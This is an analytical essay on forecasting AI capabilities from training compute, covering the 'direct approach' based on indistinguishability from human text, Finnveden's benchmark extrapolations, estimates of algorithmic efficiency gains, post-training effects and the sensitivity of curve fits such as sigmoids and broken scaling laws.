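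Putting the two formulas together gives the compute needed to last n tokens:

C = [1070 × n / (s × ln r)]^6.5

The exponent of 6.5 largely determines the results. Producing a passing text ten times as long takes 6.5 more orders of magnitude of compute, and so does fooling a judge who is ten times as quick.

Suppose the slowdown is 10 and the judge stops at odds of 10 to 1. For a 200-token abstract to pass for a person's, the model's loss must be within 10 × ln 10 / 200, or about 0.115, of the entropy. That takes about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.3 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. A 4,000-word scientific paper is about 4,800 tokens by Liu's conversion, so the loss must be within about 0.0048 of the entropy. That takes about 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP, or 11.2 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3.

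The table shows the compute in FLOP for other judges and for a text of intermediate length.

| Judge | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 4,800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ideal (slowdown 1) | 2 × 10³² | 6 × 10³⁶ | 2 × 10⁴¹ |
| slowdown 10 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10³⁴ |
| slowdown 50 | 2 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10³⁰ |

With a slowdown of 10, the formula implies that the judge would need about 170 tokens to recognize GPT-4's text as machine-written and about 280 to recognize Grok 4's. Liu estimates that the paper-writing model would cost around 200 years of world economic output, assuming that GPT-4 cost $10 million to train. At Epoch AI's 2023 price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the model would cost about five times as much. Liu concludes that the first AI able to get papers through peer review won't be a scaled-up GPT, because a cheaper method will almost certainly come first.

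### How slow are real judges?

The slowdown factor matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it well. Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90% sure who wrote it. The experimenters would reward speed and good calibration, then compare the volunteers with an ideal judge. Liu points out that the ideal judge's answer depends on exactly how likely a person was to write each phrase, which nobody knows. He suggests having people tell two language models apart instead, because the probabilities are known for both.

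Liu also roughly estimates the slowdown from *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players were right 60 to 70% of the time after seeing perhaps 30 to 50 tokens from their partner. Liu compares this with how quickly an ideal judge would recognise a model with GPT-4's compute, and gets a slowdown of 5 to 14. But the game used several models whose developers hadn't published their losses. Players could also ask questions, which should make a bot easier to catch than in a test where the judge only reads.

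Epoch AI used a much higher slowdown, based on a poll of its staff. Their guesses had a median of 53, a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290. The table gives a reason to doubt the upper half of this range. At a slowdown of 50, a model trained with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's compute could write 200 tokens that people would fail to recognise as machine-written. It is hard to believe that such text would fool a careful reader, given how incoherent GPT-2's writing was.

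### Why the result is an upper bound

The method assumes that a model is at least as competent as the people it imitates if nobody can tell its work from theirs. Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate this with chess. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves on average to tell the model from another grandmaster. Most games end well before that, so the model probably plays about as well as a grandmaster, and the compute used to train it is enough for grandmaster-level play.

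Producing text that passes for a person's may require far more compute than competence does, because a model can be competent without imitating people. A program can play Go extremely well, for example, in a style that no one would mistake for a person's. The compute needed for perfect imitation is therefore an upper limit on the compute needed for the skill. Finding a way to acquire the skill that uses less compute would lower the amount needed without changing that limit.

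Barnett was most interested in the application to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He took writing scientific papers as the test task. His central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 training methods, about 6.5 to 11.5 OOMs above GPT-3. He thought 10⁴⁰ FLOP, about 16.5 OOMs above GPT-3, was a reasonable hard upper bound. He reached these figures by asking how long a text Chinchilla could write coherently. Someone who thinks it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post should choose a slowdown between 10 and 50. With those slowdowns and a 4,800-token paper, the table gives almost exactly his central range.

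Even the low end of this range is above the three to six OOMs that Finnveden expected near-maximum benchmark scores to require. Most benchmark answers are a few tokens long, so a model can get them right while readers can still tell that a machine wrote its longer text.

Epoch AI later turned the method into a forecast of dates. It replaced the length of a single paper with a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which its staff thought had an 80% chance of containing the right value. The middle of that range, about 21,000 tokens, combined with a slowdown of 53, gives about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Because this is an upper bound, Epoch AI moved the estimates closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of the largest training runs at the time. It multiplied the distance in orders of magnitude by five-sevenths, so an estimate of 10³² becomes 10³⁰. It also lowered the probability of values near 10²⁵, since models of that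 size had not been transformative.

With further assumptions about spending, hardware and better algorithms, the January 2024 version gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Epoch AI warns that this figure comes from a simple extrapolation and is not its overall view. Its article *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues for only a 47% chance by 2043.

If the guesses about text length and slowdown are independent, the 80% range for compute spans about 18 orders of magnitude before Epoch AI's adjustments. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's brain-based forecast for spanning more than 20. They can reasonably reply that experiments could narrow their range, since researchers can measure slowdown. Barnett nevertheless thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI.

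### The loss that scaling can't remove

The calculation treats the fitted value of E as the true entropy of the text. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls E a dangling parameter because researchers can only estimate it while fitting the rest of the scaling law. A commenter on Barnett's post objected that E is only the lowest loss that one type of model can reach with one kind of training, so a different design could have a lower limit. Barnett replied that E should equal the entropy if the models are flexible enough, but he accepted that real ones probably aren't, partly because they can only take in a limited amount of text at once.

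A small error in E can invalidate the whole estimate. If the true entropy were 1.68 rather than 1.69, a difference of less than 1%, even an infinitely large model would have a loss 0.01 above the entropy. A judge with a slowdown of 10 would catch it after about 2,300 tokens, so no amount of compute would let it write a 4,800-token paper undetected. Gwern's target loss of 0.86 would also be unreachable under a law with a floor of 1.69, though he was working with different text.

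Other methods don't determine the entropy precisely either. Liu converts 1.69 per token to about 0.54 bits per character, while most of the estimates he collects, from guessing games and text compression, are around 0.8. Nearly all of these estimates are upper limits, and they come from different texts, so they don't contradict the lower figure. But they are much too imprecise to confirm it to within 0.01 per token.

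The scaling law may also be slightly wrong. In April 2024, Epoch AI tried to reproduce Hoffmann's fit from the published graph and found that the printed formula did not match the data. A month later, the research group Convergence Analysis put Epoch AI's corrected values into the Direct Approach, and the forecast date for transformative AI moved earlier. Convergence Analysis also found that plausible changes to the slowdown or the text length could completely change the forecast.

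### Nine orders of magnitude past GPT-4

Assuming a slowdown of 10 and a 4,800-token paper, the training run would need 9.4 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4 is estimated to have used. Nobody has tested a scaling law over a range close to that wide. According to Hoffmann's formula, the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁵ parameters and would train on about 3 × 10¹⁸ tokens. That is about 200,000 times as much text as Llama 3 used, and far more than all the text Finnveden counted.

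Epoch AI suggests that developers could make up for a shortage of text with images, video and model-generated text. This might well make a model more capable, but it is less promising for imitating human writing. Model-generated text is not a sample of what people write, and a model trained on it could learn the patterns that a judge looks for.

The forecast also applies Hoffmann's law, which describes ordinary web text, to scientific papers. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) stresses that such laws hold only for the distribution of text on which the models trained. When commenters raised this mismatch, Barnett agreed and said he had no data for scientific text. One commenter also noted that a model could lower its average loss by getting better at text unrelated to science, without getting better at research.

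### Can the judge's errors be averaged?

Sempere thought people probably misread some clues, taking them as evidence for a person when they point to a model, and reading more text would not reliably fix that. He doubted that people are simply slower versions of an ideal judge, because if they were, they could notice their own caution and correct for it.

He also worried that a model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make an error that no person would make, like the malformed hands in some computer-generated pictures. Its average distance from human text could be very small, yet one such error would immediately reveal that a machine wrote the text. The formula works best when evidence builds up gradually, so it may poorly predict how long a particular text will pass for a person's.

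Another weakness is that the training loss measures how well the model predicts text by people, but in the test the model has to continue its own text. The result depends on how unlikely people would be to write that text. Liu treats this quantity and the training loss as nearly equal, which is reasonable only when the model is already very close to people. GPT-2 predicted text much better than it wrote it, which suggests that the two can differ.

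### Does a convincing paper need a competent author?

A judge who sees only the text can't rerun an experiment, so a paper with invented measurements could pass if the numbers looked real, although its author would have discovered nothing. Barnett's argument assumes that the papers are of high quality and not fraudulent, but the formula doesn't include that condition. A commenter similarly said that most science requires looking at the world as well as learning patterns from text. Barnett agreed and said that his main aim was to predict when models could reason reliably over long texts.

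The upper bound holds for expert work only if the model imitates experts specifically, since a model that can't be told apart from the average web author is only as competent as that author. In 2021, Barnett pointed out that a perfect imitator asked for a proof of a famous unsolved problem might produce a crank's proof or a hoax, because that is what people usually write under such a heading.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between imitation and competence, because it rewards a model for results, such as a correct answer or a working program, whether or not a person would have written the same words. It can make a model better at a task and easier to recognise as a machine at the same time, as with the Go program. The upper bound can still hold, because imitating an expert would still be one way to reach expert level. But the loss on human text no longer shows how close the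 model is to that level, and the formula does not include the compute spent on reinforcement learning.

Barnett had listed the use of loss as a weakness from the start, and thought forecasters might need benchmark results after all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) later found that fitting benchmark accuracy directly to training compute gave better extrapolations than first predicting the loss and then the accuracy. Epoch AI has also tested models' competence without checking whether their work looks human. According to its *Our latest work*, in November 2026 it gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

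## Did the estimates hold, and how much of the gain came from compute?

Benchmark forecasts are easier to check than forecasts about convincing text, because developers publish scores for new models. Finnveden checked his 2020 curves in 2022 and 2023, and both times the new models' average scores were close to the trend. But the new models were also trained with better methods, which should have put their scores above the trend.

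### PaLM, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 on the 2020 curves

*PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) added Google's PaLM to Finnveden's graph and kept the sigmoids he had fitted to GPT-3. Google did not report PaLM's loss, so he estimated it from the model's size and the amount of training text. A year later he added GPT-4 and PaLM 2, using Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute and leaked figures of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens for PaLM 2.

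| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tests compared | Average | Above the curve | Below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | most of the GPT-3 suite, few-shot | on trend | SuperGLUE | missing words and endings, Winograd, question answering |
| PaLM 2 | about 7 × 10²⁴ | most of the GPT-3 suite, one-shot | on trend | SuperGLUE | missing words and endings, Winograd, question answering |
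| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | four tests | on trend | ARC | WinoGrande, DROP |

Both Google models followed the trend on common-sense and reading tests. PaLM also improved a lot on ANLI, which Finnveden didn't find very surprising, since a sigmoid rises fastest in the middle.

The PaLM result is the better test of the forecast, because it covers many benchmarks and the curves had not yet been adjusted to any later model. GPT-4's developers reported results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, and GPT-4 was already close to the maximum on some of them. GPT-4 also matched the trend only on average, scoring above the curve on one benchmark, below it on two, and on the curve on HellaSwag.

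Finnveden thought the agreement was less impressive than it looked. PaLM came two years after GPT-3, and its developers said they had improved their methods. If better methods had made each unit of compute three times as effective every year, PaLM should have scored like a GPT-3-style model with nine times PaLM's compute. He therefore judged PaLM's result to be slightly below trend. He drew the same conclusion about GPT-4, which also had the advantage of fine-tuning.

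### What the Chinchilla law changed

The original graph relied on Kaplan's scaling law. In 2023, Finnveden redrew it using Hoffmann's law for the part of the loss that scaling can remove:

reducible loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, the two terms are 0.042 and 0.192, which add up to 0.234. Most of PaLM's remaining loss therefore came from having too little text. With the best split between parameters and text, about 7 × 10²³ FLOP would have reached the same loss, less than a third of what Google used.

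The GPT-3 models needed an extra step because the smaller ones had trained on far more text than Kaplan's rule recommends, but OpenAI had probably not tuned them to make good use of it, so Hoffmann's formula would have overrated them. Finnveden instead took each model's published loss and found the smallest parameter count and amount of text that would produce it under Kaplan's law. He then put those numbers into Hoffmann's formula. Compared with using the real sizes, this changes the estimated compute by a factor of about 4 for the smallest models and 1.6 for the full GPT-3. This method assumes that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams were about equally good at training models when each followed its own rule.

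Changing the scaling law, with no new benchmark scores, lowered the estimated compute for a 90% average from about 10²⁸ FLOP to about 5 × 10²⁶. That moved the estimate from 4.5 OOMs above GPT-3 to 3.2, which is near the bottom of the range Finnveden gave in 2020. Reaching 95% would take about two more OOMs.

A commenter on the PaLM update had expected a larger saving. He overlaid Hoffmann's graphs, extended the lines, and estimated that 10²⁵ FLOP would now achieve what had previously needed 10²⁷. Finnveden replied that this counted some of the saving twice, because the amount of text in his own 2020 forecast already grew faster than under Kaplan's rule.

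The same discovery made forecasts based on the brain more pessimistic. Cotra's method sets the number of parameters by comparison with the brain's synapses, then estimates how much text a model of that size needs. A recalculation in the comments, using Hoffmann's law, raised the requirement for a one-trillion-parameter model from about 160 billion tokens to 21 trillion, and the median compute estimate by about 2.5 OOMs. The two kinds of forecast therefore moved almost four OOMs relative to each other.

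### The BIG-Bench forecast

David Owen's 2023 study for Epoch AI, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, used the same two steps as Finnveden on more data. It covered 36 models of different sizes from 11 model designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The tests were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers.

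Owen converted each model's estimated loss into "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach that loss when divided optimally between parameters and text. This let him compare models with very different ratios of text to parameters. He fitted sigmoids to the benchmark scores and extended them to larger models. He forecast that models would pass the human score on BIG-Bench, which he put at 80%, at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2.3 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's actual compute. He gave about a 90% chance that this would happen by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

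Later models are hard to compare with this forecast because developers now mostly report scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the harder tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best open models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP reach 70% on it. From there, scores would have to rise by only 5.6 points per OOM to reach 80% at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. HellaSwag scores rose faster than that between GPT-3 and GPT-4, even though they were closer to the maximum.

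The forecast therefore probably did not underestimate the compute needed. The evidence is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues describe the top 2% of models after post-training, whereas Owen fitted his curves to typical models. Grok 4's estimated compute equals the upper figure of 5 × 10²⁶, but xAI does not appear to have published its score on the full BIG-Bench.

### How close later models are to 90%

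Grok 4 was also trained with the amount of compute at which Finnveden's revised curve reaches a 90% average. No average over his 11 categories appears to have been published for Grok 4 or any other model from 2025 or 2026, so we can't tell whether the average has crossed 90%, or exactly where. Individual tests give a partial answer, and the table shows some of the highest scores reported for each, normalised with a ceiling of 100%.

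| Test | Model | OOMs above GPT-3 | Score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | PaLM | 0.9 | 89.7% | 90% |
| HellaSwag | GPT-4 | 1.8 | 95.3% | 94% |
| TriviaQA | Kimi K2 | 1.0 | 85.1% | 85% |
| WinoGrande | GPT-4 | 1.8 | 87.5% | 75% |
| ANLI, round 3 | Llama 3, largest version | 2.1 | under 70% | under 55% |

Scores on predicting missing words and story endings reached 90% within two orders of magnitude (OOMs) of GPT-3's compute, sooner than forecast for the average. ANLI was still far below 90% at 2.1 OOMs. Its normalised score rises to at most 67% if the ceiling is 5% above the checkers' 84%. Even then, the other ten categories would have to average 92% to bring the overall average to 90%. Given the scores on WinoGrande and TriviaQA, the overall average was very likely still below 90% for base models of Llama 3's size. This is consistent with the revised forecast of 3.2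 OOMs but does not confirm it.

### From raw to effective compute

Counting raw operations treats a FLOP spent in 2020 as equal to one spent in 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, explains the usual correction. Suppose a new method reaches an old level of ability with a third of the compute. A developer who uses it has, in effect, three times the compute budget. Effective compute is the training compute multiplied by this gain. In orders of magnitude, the gain is added:

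effective OOMs = raw OOMs + years × log₁₀(yearly gain)

Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three well-known ones. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times a year in 2025, and a study of prices estimated about 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that estimated 2 to 6 times a year.

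Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get a higher figure. They put 179 models on one scale of ability by combining 38 benchmarks. Within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, the developers used the same methods at every size, so differences in ability should come from compute alone. On average, ability rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, ability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is then

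e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The slope of 0.168 is the weak point. The Llama 3.1 models alone give a slope of 0.12 and a gain of about 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues could not explain why these models differ from the older ones. Across all three generations, the estimates range from 1 to 50 times a year.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of ability. A weighted average over levels gives a gain of 1.76 orders of magnitude a year. In the discussion of the post, a critic argued that this is too high because developers of newer models aim more of their training at benchmarks and test questions leak into the training text over time. The critic added that reasoning training lets a model use more compute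 when it answers, so part of the compute saved in training is used in answering instead. The estimate also describes how quickly others can catch up with an existing ability, which may differ from how quickly the best models improve.

Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The table applies three possible rates to models released about two, three, four and five years after GPT-3.

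| Model | Raw OOMs above GPT-3 | Effective OOMs at 2× a year | At 3× a year | At 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3, largest version | 2.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 8.2 |

In 2020, Finnveden thought a gain of 10 to 100 times in five years was plausible. That is 1.6 to 2.5 times a year, which is lower than most of the later estimates.

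These effective figures do not fit his curves well. If better methods multiplied effective compute by 3 each year, GPT-4 would already have had the 3.2 OOMs at which the revised curve reaches a 90% average. Yet its four scores matched the trend for its raw compute, 1.8 OOMs above GPT-3. One reason may be that these benchmarks were nearly solved, so a large gain in effective compute added only a few points. Some of the gain may also be counted twice, because the revised curve already includes Hoffmann's rule, which is itself a better method. Or better methods may have helped much less on these older tests than on the benchmarks in later studies.

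### Where the efficiency came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the improvements that could account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

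Two changes became more valuable with scale. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, which GPT-3 uses. In the small experiments, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The second was the switch from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's. Extrapolated to the compute used in 2023, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for multiply to 3,360 times, including a factor of 352 from the Transformer and 3.7 from Hoffmann's rule.

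GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the largest of these gains came before the starting point of the 2020 forecasts. The other gains together come to about 9.5 times (3,360 / 352), or one OOM, and GPT-3 already had some of those. This would help explain why PaLM and GPT-4 were not far above the trend. The calculation is rough, because it extrapolates by five OOMs from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP. It also leaves out post-training and most of the improvement in training text.

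Better training text could account for much of the rest. Developers now filter web pages heavily and add text written by other models, much of it aimed at tasks the developers care about. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, which corresponds to a 2- to 5-fold gain per year.

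Some of these savings leave out the compute used to train another model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute, but it needed a trained BERT to learn from. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but doesn't necessarily help a developer go beyond it.

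### What post-training added

Base models only continue text, so developers train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best post-trained models at the same pre-training compute. Base models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends heavily on knowledge. They were far behind on competition mathematics and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Post-training apparently improves how models use their knowledge more than it adds to that knowledge.

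Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers led to reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates how much more pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match one, using a curve fitted to the compute and scores of OpenAI's ordinary models. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the reasoning model o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about 9 times the pre-training compute, although o1's extra training probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

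Across several mathematics and science tests, the central estimate was about 10 times, with results between 1 and 100. Comparisons of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so if the total is 10, each contributed a factor of about 3. This split is uncertain because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.

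Longer thinking also makes every answer more expensive, whereas extra training compute with the same effect would be paid for only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens when Epoch AI turned on extended thinking.

About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including one in which models identify where a photograph was taken. The gains were largest in mathematics, where a program can check answers. Nobody has made the same estimate for the whole GPT-3 suite, so the factor of 10 can't simply be applied to Finnveden's forecast.

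### What a fixed budget can reach

To see how much methods improved, one can also hold compute constant and compare scores over time. Zhang and colleagues did this with about 7,000 models and versions of models from 2022 to 2026, mostly from a public leaderboard for open models. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed. They call this a capability boundary. At 10²⁴ FLOP, or half an OOM above GPT-3, the estimates were:

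| Test | What it covers | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | varied reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | multi-step reasoning about stories | 54% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% |

They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If methods were improving quickly, many more than 2% of the newer models should have exceeded the old boundary. On four of the six tests, the share that did was within two percentage points of the expected 2%. The exceptions were mathematics, where the boundary kept moving up, and to a lesser extent IFEval. The old boundaries also mostly held for 2,400 more models released up to March 2026, again except in mathematics.

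This is hard to reconcile with a general gain of 3 times a year. Such a gain would have raised an attainable MMLU-Pro score of 56% to around 70% between mid-2024 and March 2026, based on the relationship between compute and scores in a separate study discussed below. The leaderboard's testing method may be part of the explanation. On the four stable tests, the leaderboard compares the probabilities of the answer options, so a model cannot reason in writing, whereas on the mathematics test the model writes out a solution. The results are therefore good evidence that open models did not improve much at answering immediately, but they provide little evidence about reasoning models used in the normal way.

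Small models improved a lot. Between the earliest and latest models, the attainable score at 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. This is consistent with the stable boundary on MMLU-Pro, because newer models of that size train on much more text and therefore use more compute.

Some of the gain in mathematics could come from training on questions similar to those in the tests, which can raise a score without an equal improvement in ordinary use. Training on the test questions themselves can do the same. Zhang and colleagues looked for leaked questions by comparing results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition from February 2025, with results on an older test, MATH-500. Models released after the competition could have seen its questions. Their AIME scores were slightly higher than expected from their MATH-500 scores, but with 90 models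 the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The comparison cannot detect training on similar questions, because that would raise both scores.

### How much was due to compute

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute. They analysed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.79, which would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%. Going from 50% to 90% would require 2.8 orders of magnitude more compute.

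Methods shared across the industry improved by a factor of 7.5 over the same period, while the compute of the top-scoring models grew about 5,000-fold. In log-odds, compute adds 2.9 and shared methods add 0.7, so compute accounts for about 80% of the two combined. Developers also differed in efficiency by up to 61 times, but mainly in how well they trained smaller models.

The 5,000-fold increase from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 is probably too high to represent the industry. Training Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI has not published the actual figure. Llama 2 70B is also a low starting point, because GPT-4 came out earlier and used far more compute.

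The 7.5-fold gain in shared methods works out at roughly 3.5 times a year. If compute grew at a more typical rate, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates at 5 times a year, it would account for about 56% of the combined growth in effective compute. Mertens and colleagues' own estimate of efficiency is therefore compatible with a much larger role for methods than their headline suggests.

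The ability scale of Ho and colleagues gives a similar result. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and Grok 4 scores 2.51. Grok 4 had about 25 times as much compute. At the average Llama slope, that would add 0.54, or 59% of the difference. The share is 42% with the lowest slope and 71% with the highest. The rest would come from better text, better methods, post-training and longer thinking, whose effects can't be separated with this calculation.

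Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores higher on the same scale, with 2.65 in its high-effort setting compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. At the average Llama slope, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's compute to get that improvement from scale alone.

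## How far wrong can such an estimate be?

Converting a difference in scores into a difference in compute magnifies any error in the slope. In the comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5, using the slope of the Llama 3.1 models alone changes the factor from 28 to about 106. A forecast beyond the existing models can be much further off, because it also depends on the shape of the curve.

Suppose models trained with 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP have normalised scores of 40%, 50% and 60% on some benchmark. A straight line and a sigmoid both pass exactly through these scores. A third option, as with the SAT analogies, is a curve on which each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute removes the same share of the remaining errors. That share is a fifth here, because errors fell from 50% to 40% in the last step. This curve misses the lowest score by only 2.5 points. The table shows how many OOMs of compute beyond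 10²⁴ FLOP each curve requires.

| Target | Straight line | Sigmoid | Fixed share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, ceiling 100% | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| 95%, ceiling 100% | 3.5 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 90%, ceiling 95% | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| 85.5%, ceiling 95% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The three curves are almost the same where there are data, but their estimates for 90% differ by a factor of about 1,600. Raising the target from 90% to 95% adds half an OOM on the straight line, 1.9 on the sigmoid and 3.1 on the curve with a fixed share of errors. In Finnveden's revised forecast, the same increase took about two more OOMs, similar to the sigmoid.

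The lower half of the table shows what happens if bad questions put 5% of the marks out of reach. Keeping the target at 90% then raises the compute estimate, because 90% is now very close to the ceiling. Changing the target to 90% of the new ceiling, which is 85.5% on the old scale, lowers the estimate. Depending on the target, the sigmoid's estimate can rise by 1.1 OOMs or fall by 0.5. Keeping the target fixed makes more sense for comparisons with people, because revising the ceiling doesn't change the human score on a test.

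### Curves with breaks

Finnveden's choice of sigmoids drew an objection from Ethan Caballero, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal. Caballero, in *All of Ethan Caballero's Comments + Replies*, told him that sigmoids do not extrapolate the performance of neural networks accurately, and recommended a "broken neural scaling law" instead. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, had proposed this formula the year before. With a single break, it is

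y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here y can be the error on a benchmark and x the training compute. The constant a is the error that remains however large x becomes, and any error above a is avoidable. Well below d, the term in square brackets is close to 1, so the avoidable error falls as x^(−c₀). If the models are still guessing, c₀ is zero and the error stays flat. Well above d, the bracketed term adds a factor of roughly (x/d)^(−c₁), so the error falls faster if c₁ is positive. The break is at d, and f controls how gradual it is. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the avoidable error follows one straight line before the break and another after it.

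Unlike an ordinary power law, the formula can describe long flat stretches, sudden improvements and scores that get worse before they get better. Caballero and colleagues compared it with four older formulas on 20 language tasks, fitting each formula to results from smaller amounts of training data and checking its predictions for larger amounts. Their formula extrapolated best on 15 tasks, and no other was best on more than two. One of the older formulas, which includes the ordinary sigmoid as a special case, was not the single best on any task.

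This supports Caballero's objection, but only ten of the 20 results were benchmark scores. The others were losses, which are much easier to extrapolate. The broken law did best on seven of the ten benchmark scores, often by a small margin. On one version of a unit-conversion task, its error was about seven times that of the best formula.

As Finnveden understood it, the advice was roughly to plot the logarithm of the remaining error against the logarithm of compute, find the longest run of final points that lie on a straight line, and extend that line. He recognised that this leaves out gradual breaks still in progress, but he thought his data were much too noisy to extend a line from the last few points. He suggested that it would be more practical to fit a power law only to scores above about 50%. If that works better than a sigmoid, the speed at which models rise above chance is a poor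 guide to how fast they approach the maximum, which he found plausible.

In the invented example, the curve with a fixed share of errors is a power law through the last two points, so it is a simple version of this method. It is also the most sensitive to noise. If the last score were 62% instead of 60%, the curve would reach 90% after 4.9 OOMs, and if the last score were 58%, it would take 8.2. With the same changes, the estimate from a sigmoid fitted to all three scores would range only from 3.8 to 5.1 OOMs. The sigmoid is steadier because it uses more of the data, but this is an advantage only if the scores do follow a sigmoid.

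A broken law with one break has six constants to estimate, and each further break adds three. The GPT-3 paper gives eight scores per benchmark. Caballero and colleagues fitted such laws to the seven smaller models' scores and predicted the largest model's score. They show some tasks where this worked, but say that many others would need considerably more than seven points. So Finnveden was right to worry about noise on these benchmarks, even if sigmoids were the wrong shape.

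More data would not always help. Caballero and colleagues trained small models on four-digit addition with different numbers of examples, more than 1,000 times for each number, and averaged the results. The break came at about 415 examples, but they could extrapolate accurately only when their results extended to at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed results from about the break. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the data.

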